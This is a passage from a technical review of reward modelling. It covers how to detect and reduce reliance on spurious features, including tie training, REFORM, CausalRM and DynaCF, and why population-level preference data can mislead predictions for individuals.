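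A search for features can also stop before it has found them all. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate the value of the undiscovered features from how often the last round of the search proposes a new one. If 20 of its 200 proposals are new, the chance that the next proposal is new is about 10%. In that case, their bound on the remaining value is the last round's gain multiplied by 0.1/0.9, plus an allowance for rare but valuable features. If the last round raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, the bound would be about 0.1 points plus that allowance. The estimate relies on searches tending to find the most useful features first.

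### From a pattern in the data to a model that uses it

The RewardBench 2 analysis didn't involve a reward model, so its odds ratios don't measure how any reward model behaves. A model might learn to recognise dangerous requests and check whether the response complies. It would then rank apologetic refusals highly even if the apology had no effect on its scores.

UNMASK tests whether a model uses a pattern by removing the pattern from individual examples, keeping their meaning, and measuring how much the model's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They judged that BERT used nine of the ten patterns they had found in the training data and that RoBERTa used six.

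In one pattern, the first sentence contained a word like "there" or "is" and the second contained "no" or "none". This pattern was associated with contradiction in the data, with an odds ratio of 5.4. Removing it lowered the probability BERT assigned to contradiction by 6.8 percentage points on average but barely changed RoBERTa's, although both models had learned from the same data and the odds ratio was therefore the same for both.

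Ravuru and Srivastava put more emphasis on the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, which neither model was found to use. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the test had only 27 usable examples and the average drop was 7.4 points, slightly more than for two of the patterns that BERT was judged to use. A lack of data could easily explain the result.

The test can also miss reliance on a feature when other features carry the same information. Removing words like "superb" or "terrible" from film reviews while preserving the sentiment changed classifiers' predictions by less than 1 point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifiers don't exploit these words. But each edited review still expressed the same opinion in other words, so the result shows only that the classifiers could make similar predictions without the removed words.

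A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label. However, the pipeline often removes several patterns at once, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of any one of them.

### Searching for responses that a reward model scores wrongly

A tester can look for individual mistakes without first naming a feature. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, which uses the reward model to guide the search. The method needs a preference dataset and a language model trained to write the kind of response that people in the dataset prefer, such as a harmless one.

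The language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, REFORM picks whichever of the most likely next tokens gives the lowest reward score, with an adjustment meant to keep the text fluent. The result should be a good response with a bad score. If that response scores below the one people rejected, REFORM counts it as a failure of the reward model. To find bad responses with good scores, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks the tokens that score highest.

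The researchers tested REFORM on two safety datasets. It was more effective at finding good responses with low scores than random edits or asking a language model to vary named attributes, and about as effective as those methods at finding bad responses with high scores.

Pathmanathan and Huang then added corrected examples to the training data, enlarging it by 10%, and retrained the reward model. The new model was on average more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, though slightly less so to capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs dropped from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

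REFORM finds failures but doesn't explain them, so someone has to compare the failed responses and work out what they have in common, for instance with counterfactual pairs. The method also depends on knowing that a "good" response really is good, because a search for low scores may turn up responses that deserve them. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this with two other language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4. Such a check is reasonable for harmlessness, where most people agree, but much harder to do for one person's taste in holiday recommendations.

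### Shuffling the labels

Label permutation measures how often a search finds patterns in pure noise. The tester flips a coin for each preference pair and swaps the winner and loser if it comes up heads, which destroys any real relationship between the options' features and the choice. The tester then runs the whole procedure again, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as strong as the real data did:

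p-value = (1 + number of shuffled runs at least as strong) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

Suppose a team checks 100 independent hotel features, and the best matches 28 of the traveller's 41 choices, as in the street-number example. The p-value will be about 75%, so the match is not evidence that the feature influenced the traveller's choices. If the best feature had matched 34 choices, only about one shuffled run in 800 would do at least as well.

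The team has to shuffle the labels before searching for the best feature. If it picks the feature using the real labels and shuffles only to test that feature, it gets a convincing but incorrect p-value of about 1.4% for 28 matches.

A permutation test also has to match how the data were collected. The six pairs from a PRISM opening turn all come from four ratings, so the tester should shuffle those ratings instead of flipping each pair separately. For a claim about people in general, the tester should flip all of one person's pairs together. Flipping them separately would remove the correlation between that person's answers and make chance patterns look rarer than they are.

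Permutation tests also work for whole reward models if the tester measures accuracy on held-out pairs, since a model can memorise shuffled training pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs, shuffled independently, should fall to about 50%. If it stays well above that, information about the test labels is probably leaking into training, perhaps because the same pair appears in both sets.

A persistent correlation, such as the one between lobby size and the traveller's bookings, passes this check easily.

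### Whether the feature should move the score

These tests can show that a feature affects the score, but not whether it should. In the Safety part of RewardBench 2, the preferred responses are often refusals. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. If a counterfactual pair shows that a reward model adds a point for refusing, the model is doing what the benchmark's designers want but mispredicting what a typical LMArena voter would choose.

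Spangher and colleagues go further than most in trying to sort discovered features into ones that reflect quality and ones that are spurious. They check whether a feature reflects something outside the text, such as the time of day someone posted it, and whether it merely accompanies another feature, as first-person narration might accompany a popular genre. They also ask a language model whether the feature is valuable. But these checks concern preferences that a group shares. Their formula for a preference puts personal taste in the same leftover term as noise, so one reader's lasting fondness for first-person stories could easily count as spurious.

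Finding out whether a feature matters to a particular person requires observing or asking that person, which can be done with the same counterfactual pairs used to test the model. Suppose a model predicts a 73% chance that a reader will choose the longer of two answers with the same content. If the reader picks the longer answer in only ten of 20 such pairs, the model is probably wrong about this reader, because a result that low would happen only about 2% of the time if the prediction were right.

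## Training methods that reduce reliance on spurious features

A developer who knows that a difference between two options shouldn't matter can make the training data reflect that. Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy for spurious weights that persist even with unlimited data. The developer adds pairs of equally good options that differ in their spurious features, and randomly labels one option in each pair as preferred.

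### How ties shrink a spurious weight

Take two hotels with equally good service, one of which has a much larger lobby. If the model scores one hotel z points above the other, its average loss over the two possible coin flips is

½ ln(1 + e^−z) + ½ ln(1 + e^z)

The loss is 0.69 when z is zero and 1.13 when z is 2 or −2, so favouring either hotel raises it. Because service is equal, z is the lobby weight times the difference in lobby size. The service weight therefore has no effect on the loss, and training can lower the loss only by shrinking the lobby weight.

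Curvature is how sharply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value. For small z, the loss above is approximately 0.69 + z²/8, so a tie adds curvature only for the lobby weight, whereas an ordinary penalty on large weights would shrink both the lobby and service weights.

The equations for the best weights in unlimited data show the same thing. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data and T the average squared difference in lobby size among the ties. In the earlier notation, the equations become

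C × θc + K × θs = 2μc

K × θc + (S + T(1 − α)/α) × θs = 2μs

The only change is the extra term next to S, which acts as a penalty on the lobby weight alone.

Moya and colleagues derive a bound on the shrinkage for any number of spurious features, provided that these vary equally and independently of each other. If λ₀ is a spurious feature's average squared difference in ordinary pairs and σ² is the same quantity in ties, then

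spurious weight with ties / spurious weight without ties ≤ αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²)

For α = 0.75 and σ²/λ₀ = 5, the bound is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 5), or 0.375. So if a quarter of the training pairs are ties, the spurious weight falls by at least 62.5%.

The reduction is larger when the spurious feature is correlated with a causal one. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8 and a lobby advantage of 0.20, the lobby and service weights were both 0.22. Adding these ties cuts the lobby weight to 0.04, and the service weight rises to 0.37 because the model no longer splits the effect of service between the two features.

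Ties are decided by coin flip because the model would learn to favour large lobbies if the larger lobby always won. With few ties, the flips can still favour large lobbies, since a chance correlation across 41 ties has a standard deviation of 0.16. Training on every tie twice, with each option winning once, avoids this.

Ties can make a model less accurate on its original data source. In the earlier example with an inspector's noisy rating, lobby size carried information about service that the rating lacked. The table shows results when a quarter of the pairs are ties with the same service and rating, again with σ²/λ₀ = 5.

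| Training data | Lobby size tracks service | Lobby size unrelated to service | Relationship reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 83% | 62% | 33% |
| One quarter ties | 79% | 74% | 68% |

The model scores four percentage points lower in the original city and 35 points higher in a city where the relationship is reversed. A developer who compared the two models only on held-out data from the original city would reject the ties.

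### Results with hotel descriptions and neural networks

For their hotel experiment, Moya and colleagues looked for pairs of hotels that had nearly equal value to the traveller but differed as much as possible in spurious details. These pairs made up 70% of the training mixture.

| Relationship between spurious details and true value | Ordinary pairs only | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92% | 92% |
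| Removed | 74% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 87% |

Accuracy in the first row didn't fall, probably because the model could rely on the causal details instead. A model that still gave some positive weight to the spurious details should do worst when the researchers reverse the relationship, but this one did worse in the middle test, where they removed it. Either the ties overcorrected or the middle test is harder for some other reason.

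When a quarter of the pairs in the neural-network simulation were ties, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70%, and accuracy on data like the training data did not fall. The spurious gap fell from about 0.7 to only 0.45, so the model still relied heavily on the spurious inputs. Ties made little visible difference in small training sets, where most of the error came from having too few pairs.

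### Where the ties come from

Moya and colleagues suggest three ways to create pairs of answers that differ in spurious features. If the developer knows the spurious feature, a program can change it directly. If the developer only suspects several features, such as length, tone and formatting, a rewriter can vary each of them while keeping the content. If the developer doesn't suspect any particular feature, they can pair two answers taken from other prompts, because both will be about equally useless for the current prompt, however differently they are written.

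*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) uses ties already present in the training data, meaning pairs of answers that differ only in style. Each pair contains a reference answer and the model's own answer to the same question, with the model's answer initially labelled as rejected. A judge model found that about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, which makes those pairs ties. The method reverses the labels on the ties, rather than randomising them, and multiplies their loss by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. If p is one third, the weight is ½. One third of the pairs then push the model towards the reference style at full strength, and two thirds push it away at half strength, so the two effects cancel. The proof that they cancel covers only the start of training and assumes that the difference in style is the same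 in every pair.

### Selective Tie Learning

Some ties change the model much more than others. Training on a tie has no effect if the model already gives both options the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to pick the most useful ties from a pool, both starting with a model trained only on ordinary pairs.

One way is to estimate each tie's influence, which is how much adding it would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. Influence depends on the size and direction of the tie's effect on the weights. For a score gap of m, the size is proportional to the magnitude of the spurious difference times tanh(m/2), so a gap of 2 points has about 15 times the effect of a gap of 0.1 if the spurious differences are equally large. Some ties increase reliance on spurious features because the other weights readjust. In a linear simulation,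 the calculation correctly predicted whether a tie would raise or lower reliance 99.8% of the time.

Calculating influence requires the curvature of the loss and a measure of spurious reliance, which take a lot of computation or are unavailable for large models. The other method chooses the ties with the largest score gaps, which only requires running the model on each option. The researchers prove that, among rules that use only the gaps, this one is the best on average for small additions of ties. The proof assumes that spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in ordinary pairs.

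The table compares choosing ties by score gap with choosing them at random. The researchers measured accuracy with the spurious correlations reversed.

| Experiment | Ties chosen by score gap | Randomly chosen ties |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | About 300 for the same accuracy |
| Small neural network | 500 | Less accurate even with 1,500 |
| Hotel descriptions | 300 | Less accurate even with 750 |
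| Emojis added to chatbot answers | 500 | Less accurate even with 750 |

With 500 ties each, accuracy on the hotel task was 92.1% for ties chosen by score gap and 74.6% for ties chosen at random. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. Choosing by influence did about as well as choosing by score gap, except on the emoji task, where it did worse. The advantage over random selection disappears as the selection approaches the whole pool.

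These savings reduce the amount of training, not the number of questions people answer, because a program made all the ties. The method also assumes the ties in the pool are correct. If a careless rewrite has removed useful information from an answer, a good model will give the two versions very different scores. Choosing by score gap would then pick this false tie first and train the model to ignore that information.

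### Separating causal and spurious representations

Another approach is to keep spurious information out of the input to the part of the model that computes the score. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) first train a network to encode each text as two lists of numbers, and a second network to rebuild the text from both lists. Training pushes one list to be statistically independent of a recorded spurious attribute. The reward model then takes only that list as input.

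In one experiment, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to answers so that the phrase was correlated with correctness in training, then varied the strength of this correlation in testing. In another, the positive shoe reviews used for training discussed colour and the negative ones discussed size. The table shows each model's lowest accuracy across the test conditions.

| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
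|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Trained on the separated list | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The separated model is much more robust, but its worst results are still only 11 to 14 points above random scoring.

The guarantee for this method assumes that the hidden factors behind a text can be recovered from it, and that the spurious ones respond to the recorded attribute. It also counts every factor that depends statistically on that attribute as spurious. If the attribute is lobby size, and well-run hotels tend to have large lobbies, then service depends statistically on lobby size, and by this definition the model should discard service too.

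*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method that doesn't require a recorded attribute. It splits a language model's internal representation into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part and computes the score from the causal part alone. An extra network learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold.

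On datasets not used in training, CausalRM picked the preferred answer 85.6% of the time in mathematics and 62.3% in dialogue, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for a standard reward model. The researchers also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred training answers and 20% of rejected ones. On test data from the same source, with the phrase added to 30% of all answers, accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points for the standard model and 1.7 for CausalRM.

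It isn't clear why CausalRM resists the phrase. The phrase predicts preference in the training data, so the training objective should remove it from the non-causal list. If the representation keeps the phrase at all, it must be in the list that Yang and colleagues call causal. The limit on information might remove it from there too, but this limit would only remove features that add little to prediction. Lobby size in the noisy-rating example adds a lot, so it would probably stay.

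### Giving less weight to sensitive pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use counterfactual pairs during training instead of only for testing. They apply simple rules to rewrite the preferred answer with different formatting, wording or tone, and check how far its lead over the rejected answer moves. Each pair's weight in the loss is

weight = 1 − (average change in the lead + a penalty for rewrites that reverse the ranking)

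with a minimum of 0.1. Suppose the preferred answer leads by 1.2 points, and by 0.7 after the program strips out its bullet points. The change is 0.5, so the pair counts half as much as usual. If the stripped answer fell behind by 0.1 points, the change would be 1.3 and the pair would get the minimum weight.

The weights need to be recalculated as the model changes during training. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test where surface features are poor guides to quality, a four-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% with ordinary training, 38.5% with weights that Liu and colleagues calculated once before training, and 50.0% when they recalculated the weights throughout training. An eight-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. These are real gains, but guessing between two answers would score 50%.

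A model also learns less from a pair being given less weight than from a tie being added. If every preferred answer has bullet points and every pair is equally sensitive to them, all the weights fall by the same proportion, so each pair's relative influence stays the same. Liu and colleagues rewrite only the preferred answers and acknowledge that a rewrite may sometimes remove useful information.

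### A real preference for short answers

Using ties and counterfactual rewrites requires someone to decide which differences don't matter. Most people would probably agree that elegant prose doesn't make up for a factual error, but they differ on whether length matters.

Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users are indifferent to length and 30% want short answers. The longer of two answers to a question is slightly more informative, which adds 0.2 points to its value for everyone. Its extra length subtracts 1 point for the users who want short answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the indifferent users choose the longer answer 55% of the time and the others choose it 31% of the time. The table shows how often users choose the answer that each model ranks higher.

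| Model | Answer ranked higher | Indifferent users (70%) | Users who want short answers (30%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, ordinary training | Shorter | 45% | 69% | 52% |
| Pooled, length treated as spurious | Longer | 55% | 31% | 48% |
| Personalised | Depends on the user | 55% | 69% | 59% |

Debiasing helps here because the ordinary pooled model ranks answers for the majority by the minority's taste. But treating length as spurious for everyone removes a real preference of the 30% minority, so the model ranks the wrong answer higher for that whole group.

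A personalised model also loses a user's length preference if the developer adds identical length ties to everyone's data. A user with a weight of −1 on length would choose the shorter of two equally informative answers 73% of the time, but the ties record this user as choosing at random. Under the shrinkage formula with α = 0.75 and σ²/λ₀ = 5, the estimated weight would be no stronger than −0.375, so the predicted chance would drop to 59% or less. Choosing ties by score gap would make this worse, because a model that has correctly learned the user's taste gives the largest gaps to pairs that differ greatly in length.

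DynaCF has a similar effect if its rewrites change length. The choices that most clearly show a preference for short answers also look the most sensitive to a surface feature, so DynaCF can reduce their weight to a tenth of normal.

Ng and colleagues also prove a result for cases where nobody has recorded the spurious attribute. The method compares many labellers and recovers only the factors that all of them use, so it discards individual tastes by design. In their example, one person's judgements depend on factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5, so only factors 3 and 4 remain. The method recovers the true causal factors only if every labeller uses all of them and no spurious factor influences everybody. A preference for short answers held by 30% of people fails the first condition and is removed, while a bias that everyone shares would remain.

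CausalRM does not use a list of forbidden features, but it still learns one score for everybody. It therefore has the problem in the first row of the table if it keeps length as a feature, and the problem in the second row if it doesn't.

### Asking each person for ties

A developer could ask the person whose preferences the model is meant to predict to identify ties, which are pairs of answers they consider equally good. Choosing the preferred answer in each tied pair at random is correct under the Bradley–Terry model, which gives two answers with equal scores the same chance of being preferred. This method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which features are spurious.

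Some of these ties are already available. A participant who rates one answer 70 and another 71 has nearly tied them, and Moya and colleagues report that near-ties have similar effects to exact ones. But a near-tie between answers of different lengths doesn't show that the participant is indifferent to length, because the longer answer's extra information may have offset its tedium. The tie still helps to estimate the trade-off between information and length, but separating the two requires pairs that differ only in length.

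It takes about 50 pairs of answers to distinguish a reader who chooses the shorter answer 50% of the time from one who chooses it 73% of the time, with less than a 5% chance of error in either case. That is for a single feature, and it is already more than the average of 41 pairs per person in PRISM. Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough would reduce the average to about 25 pairs. Weaker preferences would take more pairs to detect.

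Testing ten features separately at this rate would take 250 to 500 questions, which few people would answer. Pairs that vary several features at once would require fewer questions, because each answer gives some evidence about all of those features. But this works only if the features' effects roughly add up. Strong preferences about one feature can also hide weak ones about another. A more realistic plan is to ask each person about the few features people differ on most, and to use general ties only for differences that almost nobody cares about.

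## Why population patterns can be wrong for an individual

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 40% prefer B. A pooled model trained on enough of their choices gives each person a 60% chance of preferring A. That is right for the population, but if the model has to predict each person's favourite, it picks A every time and is wrong about 40% of people. More data of the same kind can't help, because the model already has the correct percentage.

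The same 60% could also come from people with identical tastes. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, points out that everybody might choose A with a probability of 0.6. If each person answers only once, the two populations produce identical data. They differ when people answer the same question twice (assuming the two answers are independent):

| Population | Share choosing A | People who give the same answer twice | Best possible accuracy for individuals |
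|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 100% | 100% |

A personalised model can gain nothing in the first population but 40 percentage points in the second. MATILDA's *Ecological fallacy*, an article on a research-methods site at Utrecht University, gives a similar example. If 1% of teenagers report a panic attack in the past two weeks, it doesn't follow that each teenager has a 1% chance of one, because a few may have them often and most never.

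The problem grows with the number of preferences a model has to infer for each person. If ten unrelated choices each split 60–40, a model that always predicts the majority choice is right 60% of the time, but it gets all ten choices right for only about one person in 165.

Population data are still right for some purposes. Lundh (2023) argues in *Person, Population, Mechanism* that they suit questions about how common something is. A developer who has to give everyone the same answer should choose A, since it pleases more people.

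### A trend that reverses within every person

The 60–40 model is right about the majority, but a pooled model can also be wrong about everyone. Suppose three people each rate three chatbot answers of different lengths.

| Person | Lengths in words | Ratings | Change in rating per 100 extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50, 100, 150 | 5.5, 5.0, 4.5 | −1 |
| Second | 150, 200, 250 | 6.5, 6.0, 5.5 | −1 |
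| Third | 250, 300, 350 | 7.5, 7.0, 6.5 | −1 |
| All nine ratings pooled | 50 to 350 | 4.5 to 7.5 | +0.6 |

Each of the three people rated answers 1 point lower for every 100 extra words. But the people who saw longer answers gave higher ratings overall, perhaps because people who ask detailed questions get long answers and are generous raters. The answers they saw averaged 100, 200 and 300 words, and their average ratings were 5, 6 and 7, so across people the average rating rose by 1 point per 100 words.

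The pooled slope is an average of the slope between people (+1) and the slope within each person (−1), weighted by how much of the variation in length occurs at each level. Here 80% of the variation is between people, so the pooled slope is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1), or +0.6. If a developer relied on the pooled slope and made every answer 100 words longer, every rating would fall by a point.

Recruiting more people from these three types makes the estimate more precise, but its sign is still wrong. Increasing the sample from 30 randomly drawn people to 3,000 reduces the standard error of the pooled slope from about 0.04 to about 0.004, while the slope stays at +0.6. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox.

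Preference pairs prevent this reversal. Each pair compares two answers seen by the same person, so a generous rater's high scores cancel out, and the shorter answer wins every pair in the example. But a reversal can still occur when people value a second feature differently.

Suppose two readers both slightly dislike length, with a weight of −0.1. The first also values detail, with a weight of 1, and in this reader's pairs length and detail have a correlation of 0.8. The second doesn't care about detail, and in this reader's pairs the two features are unrelated. If both readers supply equal amounts of data and all the features have variance 1, the earlier equations for the best weights in unlimited data become

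length weight + 0.4 × detail weight = 0.30

0.4 × length weight + detail weight = 0.46

The pooled model's weights are about +0.14 for length and +0.40 for detail, so it rewards length even though neither reader likes it. The weight on detail is far too low for the first reader, and the weight on length partly compensates because that reader's longer answers tend to be more detailed.

### Ergodicity

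A process is ergodic if following one person over time gives the same statistics as measuring many people at one moment. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* that this requires everyone to have the same averages, variability and correlations (homogeneity), and that these must not change over time (stationarity).

The three raters fail the first condition. They react to length in the same way, but their average ratings differ, and that is enough to reverse the pooled slope. Hamaker and Schuurman give a similar invented example where everyone feels less anxious after a drink, yet heavier drinkers are more anxious than lighter drinkers. A traveller whose tastes change after getting a well-paid job fails the second condition.

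*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) compared statistics for individuals with statistics for groups in six datasets, which contained repeated mood reports or recordings of heart activity. For each person, Fisher and colleagues calculated the correlation between two measures over time. They then calculated the same correlation across people, using one observation from each person, and repeated this with many different sets of observations.

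The first three rows below come from 78 people who answered surveys four times a day for 30 days. The last row comes from a trial of a depression treatment.

| Measures | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person | Standard deviation of individuals' correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
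| Fear and avoiding activities | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Positive and negative mood | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.28 |

Fear and avoidance were half as strongly correlated within the average person as across people, and in some people they weren't correlated at all. One likely reason is that 43 of the 78 people had an anxiety disorder or depression, while the other 35 were healthy volunteers. People with these conditions probably score higher on both measures, which strengthens the correlation across people. Lundh interprets the same results as showing that a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. That may be true, but a correlation calculated from about 130 surveys has a standard error of about 0.08, so someone whose true correlation is zero could easily show a slightly negative one.

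The group average was close to the average within people in four of the nine comparisons, including the last row of the table, but individuals still varied widely around it.

Fisher and colleagues report that the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. This ratio compares two spreads of correlations, so it doesn't show that people vary more over time than they differ from one another. For fear and avoidance, it is the standard deviation of the individuals' correlations (0.23) divided by that of the cross-sections' correlations (0.11). The second number depends mainly on how many people are in each cross-section. With 7,800 people instead of 78, it would fall to about 0.01 and the ratio would rise to about 20, even if the individuals were no more varied than before.

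The standard deviation of 0.23 is more informative than the ratio. Removing the chance error in each person's correlation only lowers it to about 0.21, so people do differ in how closely their fear and avoidance are related. A more precise group average does not measure how much they differ.

In a much larger study, *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) analysed brain scans of more than 4,000 children and adolescents doing a task in which they had to respond quickly but stop when a signal appeared. Several associations between brain activity and behaviour had one sign across people and the opposite sign from moment to moment within them. The two analyses used slightly different measures of brain activity, which may account for some of the disagreement. Still, even with thousands of participants, the group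 pattern was not a reliable guide to what happened within one person.

These studies show that group patterns can be wrong for individuals. But they measured moods, physiology and brain activity, so they can't show how often this happens with preferences.

### Consistent people, inconsistent groups

The most direct evidence on preferences comes from Si's reanalysis of a small snack experiment. Each of 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. As a group, they preferred KitKat to M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's to Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matches those two rates predicts that they would choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks 88% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time.

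People may find KitKat and Fruit Snacks hard to compare and so choose between them almost at random, but differences in taste explain the result equally well. Suppose 58% of people rank KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks last. Another 39% rank Fruit Snacks first, and most of them prefer KitKat to M&M's. The remaining 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last. This population would produce the observed percentages even if everyone always chose according to their own ranking.

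Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. In the same experiment, 18 of the 31 people preferred M&M's to Fruit Snacks, 18 preferred Fruit Snacks to Reese's, and 18 preferred Reese's to M&M's. The table shows, with illustrative counts, one way this could happen if every person had a fixed ranking.

| Ranking | People |
|---|---|
| M&M's, Fruit Snacks, Reese's | 8 |
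| Fruit Snacks, Reese's, M&M's | 8 |
| Reese's, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 7 |
| Reese's, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3 |
| M&M's, Reese's, Fruit Snacks | 3 |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, Reese's | 2 |

A pooled Bradley–Terry model fitted to these three comparisons gives all three snacks the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Each person's choices are perfectly predictable from that person's ranking, but a developer might conclude from the model that people choose at random. This kind of cycle is called the Condorcet paradox.

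The cycle alone is weak evidence, because 18 out of 31 is well within the range expected from coin flips. Si's broader comparison is more convincing. In 99% of the 6,188 possible sets of five snacks, the group's choices broke a rule that any model with one score per snack must follow: if the group prefers snack A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C at least as strongly as in either of those comparisons. With only 31 people, chance must account for some of these failures. A mixture of people with different but consistent rankings could explain all of the real sets but only about 5% of randomly generated ones. The most flexible version of the explanation based on hard comparisons failed on 26% of the real sets, even though it fit 12% of the random ones.

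A separate task in the experiment tested how consistent each person was. The same 31 people said whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar, ten times per snack. Twenty-six of them never changed their answer about Fruit Snacks or their answer about M&M's. Nine of the 26 always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six had the opposite order. Seven always preferred both snacks to the bar, and four always preferred the bar to both.

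Of these 26 people, 13 always preferred M&M's to the bar and 13 never did. A pooled model would give M&M's a 50% chance for each of them. For these people, the apparent randomness in the pooled data is almost entirely disagreement between individuals. However, they may have repeated their earlier answers partly because they remembered them, and tastes in snacks may be firmer than tastes in chatbot answers.

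### When group data do apply to one person

Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings carry over to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried argue in a published reply, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, that this condition is too strict. Group findings can also carry over once the analysis accounts for the relevant differences between people.

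The length example supports them. Subtracting each person's average length and average rating from their data removes the differences in how generously people rate, and the pooled slope becomes −1, the correct slope for each of the three people. Data from thousands of others would then predict well how a new user who shares this reaction will respond to a longer answer.

Randomisation can also remove this confounding, without anyone measuring generosity. If the developer had chosen the length of every answer at random, generous raters would not have seen longer answers than other raters, and the pooled slope would again have been −1. But Adolf and Fried note that randomised experiments describe the average person. If some readers like long answers and others dislike them, their slopes still partly cancel out, as in any pooled model.

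To find out whether a group result applies to individuals, a developer needs several observations of each person in a sample. Suppose readers choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time on average, and each has judged 41 comparable pairs. If every reader had the same 60% tendency, chance alone would make their individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points. An observed standard deviation close to 7.7 would mean the pooled rate is a good prediction for each reader.

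If the observed standard deviation were 20 points, removing the part due to chance would leave about 18. If the readers' true rates are roughly normally distributed, about three in ten readers would then prefer shorter answers, despite the 60% average. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's answers would also give some indication of whether these rates change over time.

Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, propose the simpler check of reporting how many people show an effect. They invented four sets of scores for 50 people who take a test twice. In every set, the average improvement is 57.36 points and is highly statistically significant. Everybody improves in the first set, but in the last, six people do worse the second time.

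Counting people this way can exaggerate their differences when there are few observations per person. If every reader had a 60% chance of choosing the longer answer in each pair, about 10% of them would still pick the shorter one in most of their 41 pairs by chance. The count is still more informative than an average alone, and researchers often have the data for it. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) found that psychologists often report only group-level results even when their experiments would let them test individuals.

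### One person, many groups

If the whole population is too varied, a model can predict from people who resemble the target person, but the prediction can depend on which of that person's many groups it uses. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

Suppose 70% of older readers prefer short answers, but only 30% of doctors do. These figures don't determine what an older doctor is likely to prefer, and only data on older doctors can narrow it down. If there are 100 older readers and 100 doctors, with ten people in both groups, anywhere from none to all of those ten could prefer short answers without changing either percentage.

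Matching on more characteristics makes the group more relevant but also smaller. The table starts with 1,500 people, the number in PRISM, and shows how the group shrinks if the characteristics are independent and each splits people in half. The standard error is for the share of people who prefer short answers, assuming that share is 50% and each person answers one question.

| Characteristics matched | People left, on average | Standard error in percentage points |
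|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 188 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 47 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 6 | 21 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 41 |

With ten characteristics the group has almost vanished. Collecting more people would help, but every additional yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number required.

Even a large and closely matched group can be split 60–40 on a preference. Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, note that dividing people into subgroups may not solve the problem, because researchers often don't know which characteristics to group them by. Age and occupation are easy to record, but whether someone likes short answers may depend on how much they already know about a topic or how quickly they read. An association found in a subgroup can still be weaker, absent or reversed in one of its members.

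The smallest reference class is the person's own past choices. Using only those choices removes the differences between people, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because one person's choices also belong to many groups. A reader asking whether a contract is valid may prefer long answers to legal questions and short ones to everything else. If only four of this reader's 41 pairs concern legal questions, a developer can rely on those four, on all 41, or on other people's choices on legal questions. Partial pooling combines all three sources, weighting each by how informative it is.

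## How models borrow data from other people

Suppose a developer wants to know how many more rating points one reader gives a detailed answer than a short one. The reader has made only four such comparisons, but thousands of other readers have made them. Partial pooling estimates the difference with a weighted average of this reader's mean and everyone else's. If preferences and rating errors follow normal distributions, a short derivation gives the best weights.

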